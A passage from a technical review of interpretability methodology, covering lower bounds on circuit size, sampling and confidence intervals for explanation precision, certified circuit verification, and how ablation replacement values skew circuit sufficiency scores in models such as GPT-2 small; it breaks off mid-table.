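For larger pools, a lower bound can replace the exact answer. Hadad and colleagues obtain one by adapting the method that Ignatiev and colleagues use for input features. They collect *blocking sets* instead of counterexamples. A blocking set is a group of components whose removal from the full model makes it fail the test. A *minimum hitting set* is the smallest set that includes at least one member of each known blocking set. If the test is monotone, the size of this set is a lower bound on the size of the smallest sufficient circuit.

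The two-route model from the first section, for example, outputs "Mary" if either both A1 and A2 or both B1 and B2 are intact.

1. Remove components one at a time. The model never fails, because the other route still works, so there are no blocking sets of size one.
2. Remove pairs. The model fails when a pair breaks both routes, which gives four blocking sets: {A1, B1}, {A1, B2}, {A2, B1} and {A2, B2}.
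3. Find the smallest set that includes a member of each. One component is not enough, but {A1, A2} is, and so is {B1, B2}. Every sufficient circuit therefore has at least two members.
4. Test {A1, A2}. It passes, so it is a smallest possible circuit.

If the hitting set had failed in step 4, its size would still be a lower bound on the size of the smallest sufficient explanation. If a search returned five components and the lower bound was four, the researcher would know that the explanation had at most one more component than the smallest possible.

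Hadad and colleagues tried this on 50 images of digits, looking for blocking sets of up to three neurons. No circuit was smaller than its lower bound, as the theory requires. Some circuits found by ordinary greedy deletion matched the bound, which proves they were the smallest possible. But each image took thousands of calls to the verifier. GPT-2 small has about 500,000 groups of up to three attention heads, and 5.7 trillion groups of three edges.

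The lower bound requires monotonicity. In the XOR network, removing any one of v₁ to v₅ changes the output, so each is a blocking set by itself and the computed bound is five, although the true minimum is one. The usual ablation scores need not be monotone, so a bound computed with them may be just as wrong.

### Reporting the searches that fail

Searches often fail even on the most studied task. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, planned 18,480 ways to search for the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small, taking every option from published implementations. The options included seven discovery objectives, which determine how edges are ranked, and four metrics for judging the circuits. All 220 attempts to run one of the objectives crashed with the same library error. That left 15,840 ways to search, and for 8,279 of them (52.3%) no circuit met the threshold.

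| Metric | Specifications with no circuit | Share of 3,960 |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 13 | 0.3% |
| KL divergence | 2,493 | 63.0% |
| Logit difference | 2,690 | 67.9% |
| Sufficiency | 3,083 | 77.9% |

Comprehensiveness usually measures how much the output changes when the explanation is removed. The searches failed most often on sufficiency.

A sufficient circuit exists even where the search failed, since the whole network always reproduces its own output. The circuits that passed had between 10 and 10,000 edges, so a failure probably means that no circuit in that size range reached the threshold under that ranking.

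Leaving out the failures also skews the results toward the comprehensiveness metric, which accounted for a quarter of the specifications but 52% of the remaining circuits. Any average over those circuits, including Mahale's finding that they often disagree, therefore gives comprehensiveness about twice its intended weight. Mahale recommends reporting the discard rate separately for every option.

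Tests that run out of time need the same treatment. Hadad and colleagues checked whether circuits for a small photo classifier still worked under a range of replacement values, and excluded the 31% of cases that timed out. Of the remaining circuits found with zero ablation, 46.4% passed. The true pass rate could be anywhere from 32% to 63%, depending on how the excluded cases would have turned out.

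## Choosing and sampling the test inputs

When a circuit or set of words passes the checks described so far, the result applies to the collection that the test prompts came from. The evidence is stronger when the researcher tests more prompts and when the search for the circuit or words has not already used them.

### Templates, natural text and paraphrases

Most circuit studies, including the IOI study, build their prompts from templates. Templates make it easy to produce thousands of prompts with known right answers, each with a corrupted version that differs in a single word. But the resulting prompts cover a narrow range of inputs. For example, the IOI prompts that Conmy and colleagues used for ACDC have only eight possible objects, so even a large sample supports claims about only those eight.

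An average over template prompts can also hide prompts on which a circuit fails. To look for such failures, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, drew 1,000 ordinary and 1,000 corrupted prompts for each of three published circuits and ran each circuit on all million combinations. For IOI, the KL divergence between the model and the circuit averaged 5.15 but reached 14.64. In many of the worst cases the object was a kiss or a necklace, and uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suspect that components outside the circuit become active in romantic contexts. The circuit for completing a year did better, with the same most likely output as the model even in its ten worst cases. The study combined prompts more freely than the original datasets did, so the corrupted prompt could mention a different object and place, which may account for some of the divergence.

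A researcher can also vary the words on purpose. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* used a task in which the model should continue a repeated sequence, producing "D" after "A B C D … A B C". It grouped tokens into four bands by how often they occur in the training data, searched for circuits in each band separately, and then tested each circuit on the other bands. Edges that appeared only in one band's circuits also helped on the others, which is evidence that the circuits' performance does not depend on how common the tokens are.

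Changing the template makes a larger difference. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* reports a separate circuit search on each of 1,000 prompts about subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small. The templates fell into two groups, and circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between them. The paper argues that finding one circuit for the whole task may be infeasible because people can phrase a task in countless ways. That may be too pessimistic, since the templates produced two groups of circuits rather than a different circuit for each template. Still, a researcher who tests one template should make claims only about that template, and a claim about the whole task needs a test on templates that the search never used.

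Natural text, such as reviews or articles, shows whether an explanation works on sentences that people actually write, but it is harder to control. There is usually no matching corrupted version, the right answer may be unclear, and any two sentences differ in many ways, so it is hard to find the cause of a failure. Paraphrases are a compromise because they keep the content and change the wording. *WASD* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used both natural text and paraphrases. It searched for small sets of neurons that determine the next token in Google's Gemma-2-2B, using 1,820 sentences from a sentiment dataset and 2,191 paraphrased factual prompts. Because it looked for a separate explanation of each sentence, the large dataset shows how often the method works, but each explanation is still local.

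| Test inputs | What a pass supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| New words in the same templates | the behaviour in those templates, with words from those lists | other phrasings and other words |
| Natural text | the behaviour in text from that source | rare cases and other sources |
| Paraphrases | independence from wording, within that style of paraphrase | different content |
| Edits of one prompt | the behaviour on that prompt under that kind of edit | every other prompt |

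### Edits of a single prompt

For a local explanation, the researcher has to create a neighbourhood by editing the prompt. The usual edits are deleting, masking or replacing words, and adding a harmless phrase at the front. The same explanation can have quite different precision under different edits.

The Anchors method exists in two versions that sample test inputs differently. *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) describes replacing free words with random words of the same part of speech, favouring words of similar meaning so that the sentences stay coherent. *A Sea of Words* (Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, 2022) reports that the released code, by default, instead gives each free word an independent 50% chance of being replaced with "UNK". For example, "the quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" might become "UNK UNK brown fox jumps over the lazy dog".

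In a text with 100 free words, these coin flips remove between 40 and 60 words about 96% of the time. The resulting precision describes texts with roughly half their words missing, so we can't infer from it what happens when somebody changes one word. Lopardo and colleagues also note that such meaningless sentences can fool a classifier.

Replacing words with similar ones can also produce strange inputs. Ribeiro and colleagues explained a system that answers questions about pictures. One of their altered questions was "What toenail is paired in this flowchart?", and the system answered "dog". Their explanation was the word "What", meaning that for this picture the system answers "dog" to many questions that begin with "What". Odd questions are good for exposing this quirk but much less useful for estimating how the system behaves on questions people would actually ask.

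Some edits change the right answer. If we replace the second "John" in the IOI prompt with "Mary", then Mary is the giver and the model should answer "John". A model that still answers "Mary" has made a mistake, but it counts as a success in the precision score because the output stayed the same. The researcher can avoid this by holding fixed the words that determine the answer, or by checking the edited prompts and dropping any whose right answer has changed.

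Masking a word also differs from deleting it, because a model may react to the gap as well as to the missing word. *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior* (Goethals, Provost and Sedoc, 2026) replaces words with underscores and points out that the underscores reveal to the model that text is hidden there.

A neighbourhood of prompts can also be used to test internal components. Yu and colleagues hold the chosen neurons at fixed values, delete or replace words in the prompt, and count how often the next token stays the same. This is stricter than the usual circuit test, in which the circuit's components compute their own values and the prompt is unchanged. But the fixed values may be ones that the edited prompt would never produce in those neurons.

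### Filtering the prompts

Researchers often discard some of the prompts they generate. In a separate test of stability, Yu and colleagues put phrases such as "Note that," in front of the prompt. They tried phrases in random order and used the first one that left the model's output unchanged. This makes the comparison cleaner, since the explanations for both prompts are of the same output. But it also excludes the phrases that change the output, which are the most likely to reveal a fragile explanation.

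The most common filter keeps only the prompts that the model answers correctly. Hadad and colleagues used only correctly classified images in their classification experiments. This is sensible because a prompt that the model gets wrong does not show the behaviour that the researcher wants to explain. But the filtered test cannot distinguish a circuit that reproduces the model from one that is better at the task. On IOI, GPT-2 small ranks the right name first on 79.7% of prompts, so the filter would discard about 200 prompts in 1,000. A circuit that always ranked the right name first would agree with the model on the other 800 but disagree on every discarded prompt.

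Researchers who filter out prompts the model gets wrong should report how many they removed. They should also run the circuit on those prompts, because a circuit that captures the model's mechanism should reproduce many of the model's mistakes.

### Behaviours sampled at random

Language models usually generate text by drawing each token at random from the predicted probabilities, so the same prompt can produce different outputs. If the behaviour is a single next token, researchers can avoid this randomness by comparing the probabilities directly. For longer outputs, they have to generate several texts from each prompt.

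Goethals and colleagues ran the prompt "Create a horrible short story about a dog" 100 times on GPT-2 and had a classifier score the sentiment of each story. Most were negative, but some were positive. Without the word "horrible", the average score rose above zero, although many stories were still negative. Comparing just one story from each prompt could have made either prompt look more negative.

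They look for words whose removal makes a behaviour disappear, which concerns necessity more than sufficiency, but the sampling problem is the same. A researcher has to choose what to measure (such as the average score or the share of outputs above some level), a threshold, and the number of generations. They used 10 generations per prompt in most experiments and 100 for toxicity, which is rare. If a prompt gives toxic text 3% of the time, the chance that 10 generations contain no toxic text is 0.97¹⁰, or 74%. With 100 generations, this falls to 5%.

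Ten generations can be too few for common behaviours as well. One of their experiments used news headlines for which the model's continuation usually leaned to the political right. A word counted as an explanation if masking it brought the number of right-leaning texts below five in ten. If a headline gives right-leaning text 60% of the time, masking a word that has no effect will still bring the count below five about 17% of the time by chance. A headline with twelve such words would yield two false explanations on average. If the headline leans right 80% of the time, as in their example, the chance per word is under 1%. So ten generations are enough only for clear cases. One control that takes little compute is to rerun the unchanged prompt several times and see how often its own score falls below the threshold.

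Generating more texts from each prompt cannot replace testing more prompts. Fifty texts from each of 20 altered prompts make 1,000 outputs, but if the behaviour depends mostly on the prompt, the precision is almost as uncertain as it would be after 20 trials.

### Precision as an estimated proportion

Precision is a share of the whole neighbourhood, and a test measures it only on a sample. If k of n altered prompts pass, the estimate is p̂ = k/n, and a standard 95% confidence interval for the true precision (the Wilson interval) is

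$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96.$$

Here is what it gives for two samples that both pass 90% of the time:

| Passes | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 45 of 50 | 90% | 78.6% to 95.7% |
| 900 of 1,000 | 90% | 88.0% to 91.7% |

Neither result establishes a precision of at least 0.9, because both intervals extend below that value. For the lower end to reach 0.9, all 50 altered prompts in the small sample would have to pass, or at least 919 in the large one. A study that reports a threshold of 0.9 should therefore also state how many altered prompts it tested. Yu and colleagues give the threshold but not the number of prompts.

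When all n prompts pass, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is roughly 3/n. If the true failure rate is q, the chance of n passes in a row is (1 − q)ⁿ. This equals 0.05 when q is roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. The failure rate could therefore still be about 6% after 50 straight passes, or about 0.3% after 1,000. To show with 95% confidence that it is below 10%, 29 straight passes are enough.

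The same reasoning works for scores other than pass or fail. In their study of published circuits, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso wanted an upper bound on the 95th percentile of the KL divergence, the level that only the worst 5% of cases exceed. The largest of 59 independent measurements provides this bound with 95% confidence, because the chance that all 59 fall below the true percentile is 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5%. But the largest value may be far above the percentile. The 96th percentile of the sample gives a closer bound but requires 1,282 measurements for the same confidence.

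All of this assumes independent samples. The million combinations in that study reuse the same 1,000 ordinary and 1,000 corrupted prompts, so uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest conservatively counting the combinations as only 1,000 samples. Template prompts call for the same caution, because 10,000 prompts from 15 templates provide plenty of evidence about names and objects but only 15 examples of phrasing.

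### How Anchors divides its samples

A search that compares many candidate explanations needs a way to divide samples among them. Drawing 1,000 samples for every candidate would waste most of them on candidates that are obviously bad after 50. Anchors treats this as a *multi-armed bandit* problem, in which a gambler has to find the best of several slot machines. Each candidate rule is a machine, and pulling its lever means drawing one altered input that satisfies the rule and checking whether the model's output stays the same.

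The method uses an existing algorithm called KL-LUCB, which keeps a confidence interval for each rule's precision and repeats these steps:

1. Find the rule with the highest estimated precision so far. Call it A.
2. Among the other rules, find the one whose interval has the highest upper end. Call it B.
3. Draw one more sample for A and one for B, and update their intervals.
4. Stop when B's upper end is no more than a tolerance ε above A's lower end, and choose A.

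For example, say that three rules have had 50 samples each and passed 45, 44 and 20 of them. With the Wilson formula, their intervals are 79–96%, 76–94% and 28–54%. The third rule has no realistic chance of being the best, so it gets no more samples. The second rule's upper end is 16 percentage points above the first rule's lower end, more than the tolerance of 10 points that Ribeiro and colleagues used, so the algorithm keeps sampling those two. If their pass rates stay the same up to 200 samples each, the difference shrinks to 7 points and the algorithm picks the first rule. (The algorithm's own intervals are wider than these, because it checks them after every sample, which gives luck many more chances to mislead it.)

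The chosen rule must then reach the required precision, which Ribeiro and colleagues set at 95%. If the rule's interval contains 95%, the method keeps sampling until the interval is entirely above or below it. In the example, the interval after 200 samples is 85–93%, so the rule fails and the search adds another condition. The full method keeps the ten best rules at each stage instead of one.

*Nothing Else Matters* (2016), a forerunner of Anchors, used Hoeffding's inequality for its intervals. The inequality is valid for any proportion but requires more samples than necessary when the proportion is near 0 or 1. Estimating a precision to within 5 percentage points takes 738 samples with it, but about 140 are enough if the precision is near 0.9. Anchors uses intervals that need fewer samples in such cases.

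The method guarantees, with 95% probability, that the chosen rule's precision is within ε of the best candidate's. This guarantee applies to each step of the search separately, so the chance of at least one mistake grows with the number of steps. It also covers only the kind of altered input that the method draws, and confidence intervals cannot correct for altered inputs that are unrealistic.

### Searching and testing on the same inputs

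Suppose that a set has a true precision of 0.85 and the threshold is 0.9. The set should fail, but on 50 random inputs it passes at least 45 times with probability

$$\sum_{k=45}^{50} \binom{50}{k}\, 0.85^{k}\, 0.15^{50-k} \approx 0.22.$$

That is slightly more than one time in five. If a search tries ten such sets and their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 92%. Real candidate sets share members and test inputs, so their results are correlated and the chance is lower, but a search may try thousands of sets, which raises it.

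Searching for the *smallest* set makes this worse, because the search is more likely to accept a harmful deletion when the sampled inputs happen not to show the harm. The final set will tend to score just above the threshold on the search inputs and may well fall below it on new ones.

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found "active" regions in its brain. They had used the standard analysis of the time, which tested many locations without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) repeats the demonstration on BERT, a language model, with random weights. On 300 film reviews, some of the network's activations correlated with the sentiment of the review at the usual 5% significance level, although the network had learned nothing. These correlations are no longer significant after a standard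 correction for multiple tests. The paper adds that, where many explanations fit the data equally well, a false discovery becomes more likely as the number of possible explanations grows. For circuits, this number is extremely large. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review of that field, warns that many interpretability findings rest on small sets of examples and may be overfitted to them.

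More search inputs help a good deal. With 1,000 of them, a set whose true precision is 0.85 reaches 0.9 only about twice in a million tries. But a set whose true precision is 0.89 still does so about one time in six. The more reliable remedy is the one that machine learning uses for the models themselves, which is to split the inputs into three groups:

1. *Search inputs*, on which the method compares candidate sets.
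2. *Tuning inputs*, on which the researcher chooses the settings, such as the threshold, the size of the circuit or the search method.
3. *Test inputs*, on which the researcher scores the final set once and reports the result with its interval.

The third group has to be large enough that a set with inadequate precision is unlikely to pass. On a fresh sample of 50, the set with a precision of 0.85 again has a 22% chance of passing. If a researcher sees a poor test result, adjusts the method and tests again on the same inputs, those inputs have become tuning inputs.

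The second group is easy to overlook because choosing settings does not feel like searching. Yu and colleagues chose both the precision threshold and the factor by which they amplify the neurons through a grid search, which tries many combinations of settings and keeps the best. They describe no separate inputs for this, so their reported scores may be somewhat optimistic. The effect is probably small with two settings and about 2,000 sentences, but using separate inputs would have easily ruled it out.

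How the researcher splits the inputs also affects what the test can detect. If the search and test sets share templates, a test prompt may differ from a search prompt only in the name of a shop. The test will then detect overfitting to particular prompts but not to the template. A stricter test uses templates, names and objects that don't appear in the search set. For an explanation of one prompt, the researcher can do the equivalent by drawing a new sample of altered prompts after the search has finished, preferably with some edits of a different kind.

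Ribeiro and colleagues split three tables of personal records in this way, on income, reoffending and loans. They trained the models on one part of the data, produced explanations for records in a second part, and scored the explanations on a third. They required the explanations to reach 95% precision on artificially altered records. The explanations carried over well to the real records in the third part, where average precision ranged from 93.4% to 99.7% across the nine combinations of dataset and model and was below 95% for two of them.

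### Proof in place of sampling

Even a large sample leaves most possible inputs untested. For small networks, a *verifier* can sometimes prove that a circuit agrees with the model on every input in a region. A verifier is a program that takes a range for each input, calculates limits on what the network can output, and splits the problem into smaller cases when the limits are too loose to settle the question.

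Verifiers usually examine one network at a time, while this question involves two, the model and the circuit. Hadad and colleagues therefore join them into one (they call this a siamese encoding):

1. Make a copy of the circuit and put it next to the full model, with both reading the same input.
2. In the copy, fix everything outside the circuit at its replacement value, such as zero.
3. Give the verifier a region of inputs. For an image, this might be every image whose pixel values are all within 0.01 of the original's.
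4. Ask whether any input in the region makes the two outputs differ by more than a tolerance δ.

If the verifier proves that no such input exists, the circuit holds throughout the region. A deletion search can run this test at every step and delete a component only when the proof succeeds.

Hadad and colleagues compared this search with an ordinary one that deleted components after checking a few sample images. They ran both on four small vision models, about 100 times each, and then used the verifier to check whether the finished circuits held over the whole region.

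| Model's task | Sampled circuits that held | Average size, sampled | Average size, certified | Time, sampled | Time, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photos (CIFAR-10) | 46.5% | 16.5 | 19.2 | 0.23 s | 2,971 s |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 27.6% | 28.9 | 29.6 | 0.11 s | 991 s |
| Digits (MNIST) | 19.2% | 12.6 | 15.8 | 0.31 s | 612 s |
| Aircraft taxiing (TaxiNet) | 9.5% | 5.8 | 6.8 | 0.01 s | 180 s |

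The certified circuits held in 100% of cases and were only 2% to 26% larger, but finding them took roughly 2,000 to 18,000 times as long.

The 100% follows from the method, because the search only makes deletions it can prove safe. The low figures in the second column are more informative, but the ordinary search that produced them had seen only three images per circuit, none of them altered. Trying a few hundred altered images at each step would probably have produced sturdier circuits with a fraction of the verifier's computation, but Hadad and colleagues did not test this. The 19.2% is also not a precision, because a circuit counts as failing if it disagrees with the model *anywhere* in the region, even if it agrees almost everywhere.

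The figures also depend heavily on the size of the region. On the digits, 46.0% of sampled circuits held when each pixel could change by up to 0.005, and none did when it could change by up to 0.05. In the larger region, the certified circuits needed 28.8 of the 31 neurons on average, so few could be called superfluous. The figures depend just as much on the criterion. The main experiment required the circuit's logit for the correct class to stay within 2.0 of the model's. When the circuit only had to keep the winning class ahead of the runner-up by at least half the original margin, 73.0% of the sampled circuits held.

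A second version of the test varies the replacement values. The circuit runs on the original image, while the full model runs on another image from the region and supplies the values for everything outside the circuit. The verifier checks that no image in the region supplies values that push the circuit's output too far from the model's output on the original. Circuits found with zeros as replacement values passed in 38.0% to 58.0% of cases, depending on the model, and those found with averages passed in 33.3% to 63.3%. Certified circuits again passed in every case, and took 715 seconds on the digits.

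This second test becomes easier to pass as the region shrinks, because the replacement values approach the ones that the neurons would have had anyway. For a region of size zero, even an empty circuit passes. This probably explains why the certified digit circuits were smaller than those found with zeros (17.0 neurons against 20.0), and why they shrank to 11.3 neurons when Hadad and colleagues halved the width of the region. A certificate for a small region shows that the circuit tolerates slight changes in the rest of the network, but it is weak evidence that the circuit would work without it.

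None of this works for large language models yet. GPT-2 small has about 124 million parameters, some 12,000 times as many as the digit network's 10,479. On the digit network, the certified search took about 20 seconds for each neuron it tried to delete. At that speed, one pass over the 32,491 edges of GPT-2 small would take more than a week, and each proof would be far harder in the larger network. Even on small models, Hadad and colleagues had to limit each proof attempt to 45 seconds in most experiments and leave some questions unresolved.

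Text presents another difficulty because a token, unlike the brightness of a pixel, cannot change slightly. A verifier could examine a region around the vectors that represent the tokens. But almost every point in that region corresponds to no word, and a synonym may lie outside it, so the resulting certificate would not cover even simple paraphrases.

With text, researchers can sometimes test the entire neighbourhood. If a prompt has three free words with ten options each, there are only 1,000 versions, and running all of them gives the exact precision, with no need for a confidence interval. With ten free words there are ten billion versions, so researchers have to sample.

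## What is put in place of the parts left out

A sufficient set of components cannot run alone, because later layers still read the outputs of every head and MLP layer. An experimenter who leaves a component out has to replace its output with some value, and no value is neutral. Even a vector of zeros affects later layers, and the component may never produce it on real text. A circuit's sufficiency score therefore depends on both the circuit and the values used to replace the omitted components' outputs.

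*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) distinguishes two ways a replacement can harm the output. *Deletion* removes information about the prompt that the model needed. *Spoofing* adds wrong information, so that the model treats the prompt as a different one or receives a combination of signals that never occurred in training. Experimenters usually want to measure deletion. A circuit that fails because of spoofing may still contain all the right parts.

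### Five replacement values

Here is what the common types of ablation write when we leave out an attention head:

| Ablation | Value written | What the kept set has to supply | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | zeros | everything, including signals that are the same on every prompt | also removes heads that oppose the right answer |
| Mean | the head's average output over some reference prompts | whatever varies among those prompts | the head may never produce the average value |
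| Resample | the head's output on another prompt, drawn at random | whatever varies among the prompts | brings in the other prompt's names and answer |
| Matched counterfactual | the head's output on a partner prompt that differs in one detail | whatever depends on that detail | leaves in everything that the two prompts share |
| Optimal | the constant that keeps the output closest to the full model's | whatever no constant can supply | the tuning may make up for missing parts |

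The choice of replacement values changes which behaviour the circuit has to explain. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) points out that if the parts left out are set to zero, a circuit for indirect object identification (IOI) has to include the parts that make the model output a name at all. If they are set to their averages over other IOI prompts, it does not, because a name comes next in all of those prompts. Taking the values from a partner prompt can narrow the task further. If the partner only changes the second "John" to "Sally", the replaced heads still carry the names "Mary" and "John", and the circuit only has to supply the fact that "John" is the repeated one.

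Mean ablation can change a model's output even when the ablated component carries no useful information. Suppose a head writes +3 on half of the prompts and −3 on the rest, and a later component uses only the square of that number, which is always 9. Mean ablation writes 0, so the square becomes 0 and the model's output may change a lot. Resampling writes +3 or −3, so nothing changes. But if the later component does use the sign, resampling gives it the wrong sign half the time, which can be worse than giving it none. Resampling also tests only the values it draws, whereas Hadad and colleagues' certified patching covers every value that a region of inputs can produce.

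Matched counterfactuals cause less spoofing because the partner prompt is almost identical to the original. Li and Janson note that someone has to design the partner prompts by hand for each task, with their tokens aligned to the original's, and that this may be impossible for more general behaviours.

Optimal ablation is designed to keep spoofing as small as possible. It replaces a component's output with a constant, which starts at the component's mean and is adjusted by gradient descent until the model's output is as close as possible to the full model's. No other replacement that ignores the prompt can do less damage on average. A random replacement's expected loss is an average over the values it might use, so using the best of those values every time would do at least as well. For the median head or MLP layer on IOI, optimal ablation raised the loss 11.1% as much as zero ablation did,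 17.7% as much as resampling and 33.0% as much as mean ablation. By this measure, most of the damage from the older methods is spoofing.

Whole circuits also score better with optimal ablation. The best IOI circuits of 1,000 edges had a KL divergence 62% lower than with mean ablation and 88% lower than with resampling. These scores call for some caution, because hundreds of constants tuned together might make a circuit do something that it does not do inside the full model, even though a constant cannot carry information about which prompt the model is reading. Li and Janson found that, under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size as the hand-built IOI circuit had a loss only 29% lower. Under the other methods, smaller circuits had losses at least 84% lower than the hand-built one. They conclude that the older methods underrate good circuits, but the gap would also shrink if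 tuning raised most circuits to similar scores. Testing random circuits with tuned constants would help to separate the two explanations.

*MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, uses a version that needs less compute because it tunes each component's constant separately before the search begins. Training runs for up to 1,000 steps and stops early if the loss on separate validation prompts no longer improves. The best constant for one component can change once others are missing, so these values are only approximately optimal for a whole circuit.

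### Zero ablation and opposing components

In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) measured how much the replacement value matters in a model with the architecture of GPT-2 small. For each prediction, Oskin identified the neurons and attention channels that contributed most, then either removed them or kept only them.

| Replacement | Prediction changes when they are removed | Prediction survives when only they are kept |
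|---|---|---|
| Zero | 81% | 33% |
| Mean | 74% | 5% |
| Resample | 75% | 3% |

The removal test gives nearly the same result whichever replacement is used, but the sufficiency test's success rate falls from one in three to almost zero. Oskin's explanation is that most contributions in this model oppose the predicted token, and together they are about twenty times as large as the net contribution in its favour. Zeroing everything outside the kept set removes most of this opposition, so the right token can win with a higher logit than in the intact model. Oskin's main result, that eight components are typically enough to produce a prediction, also comes from a test that uses zeros, so the same effect may have contributed to it.

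*Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a study of how models adapt to low-resource languages. With zero ablation, a comparison set of heads in a 3-billion-parameter Llama model kept 69.9% of the full model's accuracy, although removing those heads lowered accuracy by only 5.6%. The paper attributes such results to redundancy or the removal of heads that interfere with the answer.

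Zeros can also disrupt a model far too much. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, zeroing all the edges outside a circuit reduced accuracy to at most 0.5% in models of 410 million parameters or more. Mean ablation left accuracy between 14% and 68% across the models, on the token-frequency band where the search had found the circuit. With resampling, circuits did slightly better on their own band than on others, and the difference was significant in every model. It disappeared with zeros and was not significant in any model with means, so the paper attributes it to the resampled activations rather than to real specialisation. The result with means is better evidence for this than the result with zeros, because circuits that almost always fail can't differ much in accuracy between bands.

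Tests that remove only a few components often depend less on what replaces them. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) removed the five heads of Llama-3.1-8B that mattered most for school maths problems. Performance fell by 40.6% when they were replaced with zeros and by 36.3% with means. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) replaced circuits in five models with zeros and then with means, and reached the same conclusions. A sufficiency test is more sensitive to the replacement because it replaces nearly the whole model, so small distortions can add up.

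### How the score of the IOI circuit moves

Fred Zhang and Neel Nanda had already compared several ways of patching activations, including different replacement values and scores. Miller and colleagues tested a larger set of choices on published circuits. They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two used the same method. They then retested the IOI circuit, which had scored 87% of the full model's logit difference, changing one part of the test at a time.

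| Change to the original test | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Ablate edges instead of whole heads | substantially higher |
| Use resampled values instead of means | lower (not statistically significant for edges) |
| Ablate at every token position, not only those outside the circuit | lower |
| Average over more reference prompts | higher |
| Calculate a percentage for each prompt, then average | substantially higher |

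Two of these results are probably connected. An average over a single reference prompt is just a resampled value, and it still carries that prompt's names. As the number of prompts grows, the names cancel out more and less spoofing remains. Wang and colleagues used about seven reference prompts per template, so their 87% would have been higher with a larger collection and the same circuit.

The score also depends on whether the test ablates heads or edges. Wang and colleagues described specific connections between heads, but their test kept whole heads, which also preserved every other connection among them. Ablating the edges outside the circuit at its specified token positions follows their hypothesis most closely, and it gives a median score well over 100%. The extra connections presumably work against the right answer on balance. Because the edge circuit overshoots, it reproduces the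 model's behaviour less closely than "87%" suggests.

Partner prompts can distort a score in the other direction. In one task, the model had to name the sport of a famous football, baseball or basketball player. When Miller and colleagues replaced the whole model's activations with means, the model was right about a third of the time, as expected from guessing. When they used activations from a prompt about a player of a different sport, accuracy was 0%. The replacement activations favoured the wrong sport, so a circuit tested this way has to outweigh evidence for another answer as well as supply evidence for the correct one.

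The choice of replacement can even change which circuit is correct. Miller and colleagues examined a tiny transformer whose algorithm was known because a compiler called Tracr had built it from a program. At each position, it outputs the share of characters so far that are "x". One edge carries only the position of each token. The circuit needs this edge under zero ablation, which destroys the positional information, but not under resampling, which leaves it intact because the positions are the same in every input. Conmy and colleagues had tested search methods based on resampling against a list of correct edges that assumed zero ablation, and the methods seemed to make mistakes. When Miller and colleagues instead used a list that assumed resampling and made all three methods work on edges, each recovered the circuit perfectly.

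### Reference prompts that match the task

*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) shows how badly an ill-suited reference can go wrong. The study looked at how Qwen3-4B learns made-up labels from examples. A prompt lists sentences with labels such as "quil" for one class and "zorp" for the other, and the model has to label a new sentence. The score is the *margin*, the log-probability of the right label minus that of the wrong one. The intact model's margin was about 1.1, so the right label was roughly three times as likely as the wrong one.

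The sufficiency test kept the heads with an assigned role and the late MLP layers, and replaced the output of every other head at the last position. The replacement was either the head's average output over ordinary text or its output on another prompt of the same kind with the same two labels.

| Heads kept | Margin with ordinary-text averages | Margin with matched prompts |
|---|---|---|
| The named heads | −0.79 | 0.67 |
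| A random set of similar size | −0.83 | 0.16 |
| None | −0.82 | 0.19 |

When the left-out heads are replaced with their averages over ordinary text, the named heads do no better than keeping no heads at all. When the replacements come from matched prompts, the named heads keep 59% of the margin and do clearly better than both controls. The two tests are not strictly comparable, because the named set had 67 heads in the first and 79 in the second. But the first test did not separate any of the sets, which suggests that the problem was the test itself. Gao and Gao found that the ordinary-text averages were 2.5 times further from the heads' own outputs than averages over the task's prompts were. Replacing about a thousand heads with such values gives the late layers an input unlike any they normally receive.

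Their first attempt at a matched reference was also flawed. The dataset stored each prompt in several consecutive rows with different labels, and the program took its replacement values from the next row. For the pair "foo" and "bar", the next row contained the same sentences with another made-up pair, so the replacement values came from a prompt with the same solution. As a result, the circuit appeared to outperform the intact model by 0.49. With a properly matched partner, it underperformed by 0.28. When the labels were real words, the next row contained the same sentences with the labels exchanged, so the error made the circuit look worse. A researcher should therefore check what information about the answer the replacement prompts contain.

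A circuit can overshoot the intact model's margin even with the right reference. Gao and Gao later enlarged the set to 189 heads, and with matched prompts its margin for "foo" and "bar" was 0.89 above the intact model's 0.55. The circuit omits part of what determines the model's actual margin, because many of the heads left out suppress the answer, though Gao and Gao call it complete within the layers where the mechanism operates.

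### Neurons that matter but carry no specific content

The replacement value can distort the result even when only a few components are removed. Yavuz's first study used Qwen3-0.6B and ten questions about capital cities, each with two options such as "A. Paris" and "B. Stockholm". Yavuz measured the logit of the correct letter minus that of the wrong one. Yavuz selected 12 neurons from two layers based on their effect when set to zero, and changed their values only at the last token of the prompt.

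The group passed every usual check. Zeroing it reduced the margin by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons did nothing. The effects of the individual neurons added up almost exactly, and the same neuron was the strongest on all ten questions, even after the options swapped places. The effects carried over to rephrased questions, and zeroing the same group on ten new questions still reduced the margin by 24%. A researcher could easily have concluded that these neurons help the model recall capitals.

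Yavuz then replaced the same 12 neurons with their values from other capital questions.

| Values written into the 12 neurons | Change in the margin |
|---|---|
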